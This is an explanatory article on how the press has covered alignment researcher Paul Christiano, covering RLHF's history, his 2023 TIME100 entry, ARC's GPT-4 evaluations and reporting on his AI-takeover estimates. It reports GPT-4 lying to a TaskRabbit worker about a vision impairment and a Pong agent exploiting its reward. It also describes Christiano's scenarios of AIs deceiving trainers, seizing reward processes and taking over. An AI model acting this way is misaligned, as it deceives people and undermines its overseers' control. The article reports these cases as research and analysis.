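# Paul Christiano in the press, including the 2023 TIME100 AI list

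## Who is Paul Christiano, and what first brought him into the news?

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. He helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Journalists have written about him since 2017, at first because of RLHF and later because of his estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

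Christiano earned a mathematics degree at MIT in 2012 and a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, the year he joined OpenAI. Daniel Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on alignment research, said he had ended up running OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano left in early 2021 and founded ARC that April. Besides doing theoretical research, ARC tested other companies' models for dangerous abilities. Its testing team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. By then, TIME had named Christiano to its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

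In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), the job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security. In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director and kept a part-time advisory post at CAISI. A month later the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) opened by reporting that he was on the boards of directors of both the company and the nonprofit, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

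### Alignment and the wrong reward

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, and a rule that looks sensible can go wrong. Christiano was still at Berkeley when he and five co-authors addressed this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper listed five research problems behind accidents in machine learning and traced some of them to designers giving a system the wrong objective.

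A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write either goal as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simplified formula will often satisfy it without doing what its owner wants. The 2017 method relies on people's ability to recognise a clean table when they see one, even if they cannot define it or control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate the task.

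### How the 2017 method works

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment, which may be a video game or a simulated robot body, and its behaviour is recorded. Software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recordings and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, is trained to fit all the choices so far, and the agent tries to maximise the reward it outputs. As the agent improves, the person's judgments on new clips correct the reward model.

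The link between choices and rewards is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Call the sum over the first clip R₁ and the sum over the second R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

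Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap between them matters. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings corresponds to a chance of winning.

Training adjusts the reward model's numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the person in the example picks the second clip, which the model gave a 27% chance, the penalty is about four times as large as if they had picked the first. Christiano and his co-authors also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, since raters sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs. This assumption lowers the first clip's probability from 73% to 71%.

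In the main demonstration, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons between clips, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that period, so a person had to watch only a small part of its behaviour. DeepMind (2017) also gave a figure of about 900, but mentioned the backflip alongside a claim that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough. That is misleading for the backflip, because Christiano and colleagues state that they judged those clips themselves.

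Contractors who knew nothing about the method judged most of the standard tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent trained on human feedback beat one standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert.

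The method worked less well when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training and then stopped. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. An agent can exploit a learned reward much as it can exploit a handwritten one, so people have to keep judging its behavior during training.

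### From backflips to ChatGPT

The method does not depend on robots, and over the next few years researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, replaced the clips with text. A person reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Researchers train a reward model to predict such choices, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. They tried this on GPT-2 in 2019 and on text summaries in 2020, when they hired a small group of contractors to get more careful judgments. Early in 2022, OpenAI used the same method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. That November it released ChatGPT, built by a team under John Schulman, more than a year and a half after Christiano had left the company.

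Accounts of Christiano's part in that history differ. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in an episode introduction that Christiano "invented" RLHF, then told listeners that Christiano "helped invent" it. NIST credits him with having "pioneered work" on the method, and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with "foundational work". According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he led the research on the 2017 paper. The short biography on Christiano's own website mentions the team he ran at OpenAI but not RLHF.

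Christiano helped invent the technique, but saying he "invented" it would give him too much credit. The 2017 paper has six authors from two rival laboratories: Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, along with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, the last three from DeepMind. They wrote that they were following the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who in 2012 and 2014 had trained agents from human preferences on much smaller problems, using hand-coded features and comparisons of whole runs instead of short clips. Their method of questioning people came largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had tested it on simulated human answers. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had already fitted a reward model to feedback from real people, in simpler settings. Christiano and his colleagues presented scale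 as their new contribution. They got the idea to work with deep neural networks, on behaviour far more complex than anyone had taught this way before, and at an affordable cost. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing.

In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread Christiano ran on 30 April and 1 May 2021, a reader asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain how. One possibility he listed was that he might "claim ideas and make it harder for others to get credit". Another was that alignment techniques might bring dangerous AI closer, because developers need them to get any benefit from their systems. Critics have since made that charge against RLHF, with ChatGPT as the obvious example. Christiano still defends the work, though he does not think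 progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment.

### The first coverage

OpenAI and DeepMind announced the backflip in June 2017, and the press covered it in two quite different ways. Engadget (2017) began with robots that revolt and exterminate or subjugate the human race, and presented the research as an effort by two leading laboratories to build programs that would not try to take over. In The New York Times that August, Cade Metz reported that the method was considered a notable step forward in AI safety research. The headline of his article, "Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves", was closer to what the researchers had done than Engadget's account.

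In a 2017 Wired piece, Lily Hay Newman wrote that Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI were concerned that "the technology's behavior may diverge from our intended goals" once AI had advanced beyond human understanding. They were not worried, she wrote, about "evil robots" destroying humanity. In December 2017, Axios picked up another Wired report on the same line of research and described the research as an effort by Google and Elon Musk, then a funder of OpenAI, to prevent an "AI apocalypse". The researcher it quoted was Amodei, who thought it saner to study the mundane faults of present systems than to talk about a problem that might arrive in 50 years.

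The 2017 coverage therefore presented Christiano as one of a group of level-headed engineers, and gave more attention to the group's method than to his own beliefs. This was a fair description of the work, and Newman was right that malice was never Christiano's concern. But readers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that he did not expect anything terrible to happen. He thought a catastrophe would come about through behaviour that diverged from intended goals. The 2017 paper already tied badly specified rewards to the wider fear that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values, and cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the point. In the 2021 thread, another reader asked how AI would have caused human extinction, supposing it had. Christiano imagined systems drifting gradually off course, rather than rebelling, while everyone yelled about it. The problems would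 be fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently. Amodei's remark about 50 years was his own view, though Axios readers might have taken it for the whole group's.

### Why he left OpenAI

A few months after leaving OpenAI, Christiano explained in the same thread that he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment. He had always expected to return to them and did not think OpenAI was the best place to do so. He would probably have gone sooner, he wrote, if his colleague Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Later headlines often introduced Christiano as a former OpenAI researcher with a warning, which can make his exit sound more like a protest than his own account does.

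Several people left OpenAI at about the same time as Christiano, and he said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he went too. Many of the people he used to talk to there had gone, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from conversations outside. The departures had also shaken up the company's safety work, and he thought this made it a good time to change who ran his team, although he allowed that this might be a rationalisation. He declined to speak for the others. He may have been tactful because he was talking publicly about a recent employer, but nothing in his account suggests that he broke with OpenAI over safety.

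Christiano was still fairly enthusiastic about OpenAI. He had stayed as long as he did because he wanted a strong team to apply the best available alignment methods to the most capable models. He wanted this partly because he thought people might fail at alignment by doing sloppy work under pressure, even if the problem turned out not to be very hard. That team still existed, now under his 2017 co-author Jan Leike, and Christiano told readers who wanted to do that kind of work that OpenAI still seemed like a good place to go.

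## What did TIME say about him in 2023, and does it hold up?

TIME included Christiano, as the founder of ARC, in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published on 7 September 2023. Will Henshall wrote the entry, a short introduction followed by an edited interview. In the introduction, Henshall wrote that alignment researchers "no longer worry" about one famous way for AI to go wrong, and presented RLHF as the reason. He also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "ask ARC" whether to release a new model. Both statements are partly right but more reassuring than Christiano's own account.

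### How TIME chose the 100

In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, TIME's editor in chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), wrote that staff spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources. They cut hundreds of nominations down to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. According to a TIME press release (2023), the magazine asked industry leaders, among others, for names. Jacobs gave no formula for measuring influence, so a place on the list reflects the editors' judgement, informed in part by the industry they were covering.

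The University of Toronto's *U of T CS faculty and alumni among Time magazine's TIME100* (2023) gives the list's four categories as leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. Christiano and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell were both among the thinkers. In the Daily Tribune's version of the list, Christiano comes right after Jan Leike, his co-author on the 2017 paper, who by then was co-leading an alignment team at OpenAI.

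Jacobs described the group as a map of the relationships and power centres behind AI, with both rivals and regulators on it, so being listed did not mean that TIME thought someone was right. By TIME's count, 43 of the 100 were chief executives or founders, but Gizmodo noticed that the list also had several well-known critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks such fears are baseless. TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as Jacobs disclosed, and Meta and Intel were partners in events that followed the list. There is no sign that these financial ties affected the choice of Christiano, who ran a small nonprofit.

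### King Midas and the reward button

Henshall began with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat. He paired the myth with a thought experiment about an AI that runs a paper-clip factory and sacrifices everything else to make paper clips. In both stories, someone gets exactly what they asked for, with disastrous results, because they left something out of the request. RLHF is a reasonable answer to that problem because it uses people's ratings instead of requiring a complete request.

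Henshall called Christiano one of the "principal architects" of RLHF, which is fair, and more careful than saying he invented it. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) dates his first writing on the subject to 2015. He had thought of starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried the method on a language model, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started the larger language-model effort in 2018, and Ryan Lowe later led the work to use RLHF in OpenAI's products.

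The words "no longer worry" are harder to defend. In the January post, Christiano wrote that he had expected since 2015 that simple versions of this approach would run into trouble and might prove "totally unworkable". One reason was that people often cannot tell whether an action will have good consequences, so they may give high ratings to actions that only look good. He was also concerned about what researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. By then it may be too late for even people with good judgement to correct it.

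He described the danger in more detail that autumn in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said an AI trained in many different situations to do whatever people rate highly may learn a general habit of working out which action will bring the most reward and taking it. Once the AI is deployed, that action could be to seize control of the process that hands out rewards, or to intimidate the people who run it. In a second scenario, the AI wants something unrelated to reward. It does as people wish during training because it knows it is being trained, and stops once it sees that training is over.

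Patel asked whether such an AI would have to know it was acting against people's wishes, or whether its designers might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Christiano answered that he and most others worry about scenarios in which the AI understands that people would penalise what it is doing if they knew, and so has to deceive them or stop them from correcting it.

This partly supports Henshall. The AI that Christiano feared would understand what people meant, unlike the wish-granter that took Midas literally, but people would still have trained it towards something slightly different from what they wanted. RLHF replaces the gap between what people want and what they manage to write down with a gap between what they want and what they rate highly. The 2017 experiments had already produced a small example, a Pong player that learned to keep rallies going without trying to score. Readers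 who concluded from TIME that researchers had solved the Midas problem would not have guessed that Christiano, one of RLHF's main developers, thought a version of that problem could end in an AI takeover.

In 2023 the evidence for this was thin, as Christiano told Patel. He thought people could get GPT-4 to show only the "barest examples" of such behaviour, and only with a lot of help, though he found it plausible that GPT-5 would provide compelling ones. By September 2026 he was much more worried. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that companies were training AI agents to get as much reward as they could. He said it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested it was "not just a theoretical possibility". The statement shows that he still worried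 about AI systems trained towards the wrong target, but not that RLHF in particular has failed, because his point covered reinforcement learning in general, where the reward often comes from automatic checks rather than human raters.

### Christiano's own verdict on RLHF

Christiano never presented RLHF as a finished solution. He wrote in January 2023 that he had worked on it partly to get other researchers interested in its flaws. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on human judgements would be impractically expensive, so they saw little point in discussing what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to get the basic method running, then move on to harder methods that build on it, such as having AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. He told Patel that RLHF was very simple compared with many things and that someone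 would have developed it sooner or later. He thought his contribution was mostly to make that happen earlier.

Making it happen earlier may have done harm, since ChatGPT relied on RLHF and set off a rush of investment. In a footnote he later added to the post, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, but they are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

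Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference to the quality of the model. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was a chatbot that was easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also argued that OpenAI could have got much the same effect by training the model to imitate good conversations, and that if ChatGPT had not drawn people's attention to the technology, GPT-4 probably would have.

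Christiano's argument about the product is convincing, because a free chatbot was easier for the public to try than a tool for programmers. His estimate of a few days is much weaker. It depends on what other companies would have done without his work, which nobody can observe, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. He was less sure with Patel, saying that the attention ChatGPT brought to AI was probably bad on balance, though he was glad it had got governments talking about the risks earlier. He also accepted that alignment work makes AI more useful to everyone, including authoritarian rulers, who would need fewer people to carry out their orders. He still thought the work was worth doing, because he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

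### What ARC did with GPT-4

OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023. According to the system card, a safety document OpenAI published with the model, ARC connected GPT-4 to software that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether the resulting program, given a rented server and a small amount of money, could earn more, copy itself and become harder to shut down, all without human help. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at this.

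The press paid much more attention to one episode from the tests. GPT-4 needed to get past a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted it to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

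Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) opened with a joke that if you give an AI cash for TaskRabbit, "apparently anything is possible". ARC had found nearly the opposite, since the model failed at the larger task. The headline also made GPT-4 sound more independent than it was. It could only write text, and ARC's staff gave it the task, asked for its reasoning and carried out its steps on the website. The model does seem to have come up with the lie without being told to, and that deserved coverage, but lying to a stranger while people do the rest is far short of hiring help independently.

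ARC published more about its tests on 17 March in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), now a METR publication. The update covered Anthropic's Claude as well as OpenAI's GPT-4, so Henshall was right that both companies had worked with ARC. That summer, the testers wrote in *ARC Evals new report* that the TaskRabbit excerpt had received more attention than they expected.

### Whether ARC had a say over release

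ARC did not recommend against releasing GPT-4 and could not have stopped OpenAI from doing so. OpenAI decided which versions ARC could see and did not show it the final one. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. OpenAI wrote in the system card that taking part in the tests did not mean endorsing its release plans. "Ask ARC" is accurate if it means asking for an outside opinion, but readers could easily think the companies needed ARC's permission.

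The testers described their job more modestly in *ARC Evals new report*, as developing ways of testing models to give early warning of dangerous abilities. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and set them practical tasks. They concluded that casual users who could not fine-tune those versions of the models were very unlikely to get close to a system that could copy itself and adapt to obstacles.

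They also found that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be more helpful and less harmful, completed three more of the tasks than an earlier version. The tasks tested abilities ARC was watching for. The difference is small, and other changes to the model may explain some of it. Still, it shows why testing an early version is a poor basis for approving the final one. It also fits poorly with Christiano's claim in January that RLHF did not seem to increase the abilities most directly relevant to risk.

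Christiano told The Economist in April 2023 that ARC might draw up a safety standard for the whole industry. Companies were not yet following any agreed rule about which test results should stop a release. He was still arguing for such a rule when he spoke to Patel that autumn. He thought GPT-4 posed little risk of catastrophe, and that companies most needed to notice when that stopped being true of their models and to have a plan ready.

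Henshall's description of ARC was out of date within three months, because the testing team, led by Beth Barnes, left in December 2023 to become METR. Christiano's own research at ARC was mainly theoretical. He served as a technical adviser and board member at METR, which now lists him as no longer affiliated.

### The missing number

Henshall's introduction gives no probability of an AI catastrophe, although Christiano's estimates had made headlines four months earlier. TIME was willing to raise the subject, and Jacobs recalled in his own article that the magazine's cover that spring had asked whether AI could mean the end of humanity. Estimates like Christiano's are hard to explain in a few paragraphs, and leaving them out may have spared him another misleading headline. The omission also made him sound much calmer than he was. In his January post, he had listed the kinds of research he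 most wanted to see, including work to safely create, in the lab, small examples of problems like "the ones that will ultimately kill us".

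## How accurately has the press reported his estimates of AI catastrophe?

Reporters have usually quoted Christiano correctly, but their headlines have often left out what he was estimating. He gave the numbers missing from TIME's entry on a podcast he recorded in April 2023, which led to headlines of "10 to 20%", "20%" and "50%". After he gave three lectures and another long interview in November 2026, headlines ranged from accurate to badly wrong, and one outlet attributed another researcher's words to him.

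### Two figures from one podcast

Bankless, which mainly covers cryptocurrency, interviewed Christiano in *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (22 April 2023). Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had become alarmed about AI after interviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they asked Christiano how likely he thought a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. He said there was maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and people can no longer stop them.

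Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) has the fullest account of how Christiano reached his second, larger figure. He expected roughly a year of accelerating change once AI systems became "a pretty big deal". He said that with so much happening so quickly, a lot of problems might feel like AI problems because they came very shortly after people built AI. Counting those, he put the chance of doom at about 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level.

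Christiano's 10 to 20% estimate was for one kind of disaster, while his 50% estimate covered several kinds together and applied only after human-level AI existed. Business Insider's headline gave the 50% without that starting point, and readers couldn't tell that "doom" covered more than AI killing people. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* repeated the figure from Business Insider. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* went further, saying Christiano predicted a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". Both called him a creator of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released long after he had left.

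Fortune's headline for Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, used the smaller figure and kept both the takeover and the deaths. Bove quoted both estimates in the article but also wrote that the calamity could come "in the near future", which neither estimate implied. Patel, who interviewed Christiano that autumn, summarised his timelines for very powerful AI as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

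In Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, Al-Sibai left out the lower end of Christiano's 10 to 20% range. Al-Sibai also wrote that the 50/50 risk begins once AI passes "the human sentience threshold". Christiano had said "human level", which refers to capability, not sentience. In Bankless's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman gave the full range but was less careful with the tone, telling readers "This is not a drill."

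### His own list of estimates

After seeing people misinterpret the podcast figures, Christiano published a list of separate estimates on LessWrong before the end of April. The list was already public when Fortune and Business Insider ran their articles on 3 May.

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from AI systems that people build and 7% from smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. He also gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

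His largest figure was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. He got this by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody could undo.

The 46% estimate is the closest match to the "50/50 chance of doom" on the podcast. But 24 of those 46 percentage points cover outcomes without an AI takeover, and only about 20 cover outcomes in which most people die. The Independent's phrase "destruction of humanity" therefore describes less than half of what Christiano was counting. Fortune's headline is much closer to the post, since his 11% estimate for a takeover that kills most people falls within its range of 10 to 20%.

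He also warned that the figures were imprecise and suggested treating them as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his work, and that he did not recommend deferring even to that one. All the estimates assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a disaster. In a reply under the post, he wrote that if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that AI built by people took over at about 50%, not 15%.

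### Three evenings in Toronto

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the lectures for Monday 9, Tuesday 10 and Wednesday 11 November, with a recording of each. Newsweek reported that the opening lecture was on Tuesday, and a caption in its second report said Christiano was in Toronto in October.

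In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) printed the longest quotations from the first evening. He dated it to Tuesday in his subheading but, correctly, to Monday in the text. Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He explained that in a takeover AI systems would be in charge on Earth, as people are now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as little effect as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover.

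The risk was hard to quantify, but Christiano said that if AI development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower because governments would slow development, but he still called it "exceptionally high". He saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, although much of the danger lay further out. He told the audience that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident.

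A week later, on 16 November, Patel published a new interview, in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen rather than for OpenAI's board. Asked about a takeover in the next year, he said the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within a year if development did not slow.

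### Where Futurism's 20% came from

On the day of Patel's interview, Futurism published Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. The full headline ends "in One Year". Wilkins quoted Christiano as saying there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

Christiano did not say this. Wilkins cited a Gizmodo article from four days earlier, Dellinger (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*. Dellinger had correctly credited the words to Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who posted them on X. Wilkins put them between two of Christiano's real remarks, so all three read as one speech. He also cut the end of Shlegeris's sentence, which gave wars and the release of bioweapons as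 examples of collateral damage. Without those examples, the 20% sounds much more like a forecast that AI will kill or enslave people directly.

The table sets the four figures from that November side by side.

| Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10%, from Christiano | AI takeover | The next year | None; his overall estimate | The Next Web: "OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%" |
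| 20%, from Shlegeris | AI misalignment disrupts normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | None stated | Futurism: "Dead or Enslaved" in one year, wrongly credited to Christiano |
| One in three, from Christiano | Superintelligence exists | Within a year | Development does not slow | Patel: "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government" |
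| Coin flip, from Christiano | AI takeover | The next three years | Development is as fast as possible | Not in these headlines; Dellinger gave the figure and its condition in the text |

Christiano's three figures can be reconciled fairly easily. If half of the one-in-three cases of superintelligence ended in takeover, an assumption made purely for illustration, the chance of takeover within a year would be about 17% without a slowdown in development. If the chance were 3% with a slowdown, and the two courses were equally likely, the average would be 10%. If development never slowed and the 17% risk applied in each of three years, the chance of a takeover at some point would be about 42%. That is already close to 50%, and Christiano expected much of the danger to come after the first year.

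Shlegeris's 20% does not conflict with the 10% either. It is a different person's estimate, and it includes wars and other disruption in which AI systems never take control.

### Which headlines kept the conditions

The Next Web reported his estimates most accurately. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave the event, the period and the number. The article added that racing ahead would raise the risk and that the one-in-three estimate applied only if the industry did not slow. "About 10%" is still slightly more exact than Christiano's own phrase, which ruled out something like 1% but could easily cover 5%.

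Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), in Forbes Australia, kept the three-year period in the headline and quoted the "high risk" in the article. It left out the coin flip, so readers could not tell how high Christiano thought the risk might be or how much it depended on the speed of development.

Newsweek's first report was Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano had limited his claim to most people in one room in Toronto, and the headline's "you" extended it to every reader. Whether it holds for a given reader depends on their age and health, since someone already seriously ill is probably more likely to die of something else. Gibbs opened the article with the full quotation, so the headline misled only people who read no further. The article then understated his warning, saying AI "may try to take over" within three years, when Christiano had warned of a high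 risk that AI would succeed.

The next day's report, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), was more accurate. It kept the "if" in Christiano's scenario of an AI system working against human control, and explained that he wanted to slow development rather than abandon AI.

Gizmodo's headline, that an AI accident is the likeliest thing to kill the audience, omitted only the word "most". In the text, Dellinger kept the condition on Christiano's 50/50 estimate. The opening was less accurate. It compared AI with heart disease, cancer and accidental injuries, and described Christiano as warning that AI could "soon" be deadlier than any of them. He was talking about how people in the room would eventually die, which could be decades away. If someone has a 30% chance of eventually dying in an AI accident and no more than a 25% chance of dying from any other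 single cause, AI is that person's most likely cause of death, even if hardly anyone dies from it next year.

Wilkins turned this confusion into a flat prediction, which Christiano never made, that AI accidents "will become the most likely cause of death in a matter of months". Wilkins also described a coin toss as perhaps the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given three years, not one, and the coin flip was his figure for the most reckless course, so he thought much better odds were possible.

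Wells's subheading was nearly as bad. It had Christiano saying that AI "will probably kill most of us". Even at the fastest pace, Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50%, and he did not think a takeover was certain to kill most people, so the chance of a takeover that kills most people must be below half. Wells's article is otherwise the most useful account of the first lecture.

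### Why the dates moved closer

Christiano's 2023 estimates implied little danger before 2030. He gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by then and takeover a 22% chance of following, for a combined risk of about 3%. This calculation is rough, because AI that arrived early might well be more dangerous. By November 2026 he was putting the risk at about 10% for a single year.

Christiano explained part of the change in his September statement on joining the OpenAI board. He wrote that AI might soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement in training or algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, who could find the next improvement faster. OpenAI had predicted that AI could reach this point within 18 months. Christiano was much less certain, and thought it could easily take from several months to several years. He was also concerned that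 alignment remained difficult.

By November Christiano had more evidence that AI was advancing quickly. Constantin reported that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In Toronto he described the previous three to six months as extremely alarming to people who followed the field closely. He said they had seen roughly what they might expect shortly before something really bad happened. These are good reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control it.

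Christiano's general view of the danger has changed less than his timeline. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 50% chance of takeover if nobody tried to avoid one, and in 2026 he gave about the same chance if development went as fast as possible. The conditions differ, but the biggest difference is that the 2026 estimate has a three-year timeframe.

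Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) made the change sound larger. It introduced Christiano as someone who had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and "be made safe". But in 2023 he imagined a transition of about a year, which is gradual only in a relative sense. He also gave humanity a 46% chance of ruining its future, so he was hardly confident about safety. Semafor quoted his warning that "most people could die" but left out its condition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included the condition, which was that people built superintelligence without more robust alignment and lost control of it.

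It is harder to tell whether he became more worried between September and November. According to Dellinger, his September estimates for a catastrophic loss of human control were 4% within one year and 15% within three. The two figures of 4% and 10% cannot establish an increase, although a headline could easily present them as the risk more than doubling in two months. The earlier estimate is also arguably "more like" 10% than 1%, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Still, the new evidence he cited makes a real increase plausible.

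### Whether the numbers are worth printing

Axios described researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. It reported that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing can calculate risks from records of past flights and failures, but there are no such records for superintelligence, and Christiano's estimates can change from one day to the next.

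Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that his numbers were best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, not the output of a calibrated model. He doubted they added much beyond that. His basic view was that takeover was a real possibility rather than an exotic one, and that the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover. According to Dellinger, he also called his September estimates subjective judgements.

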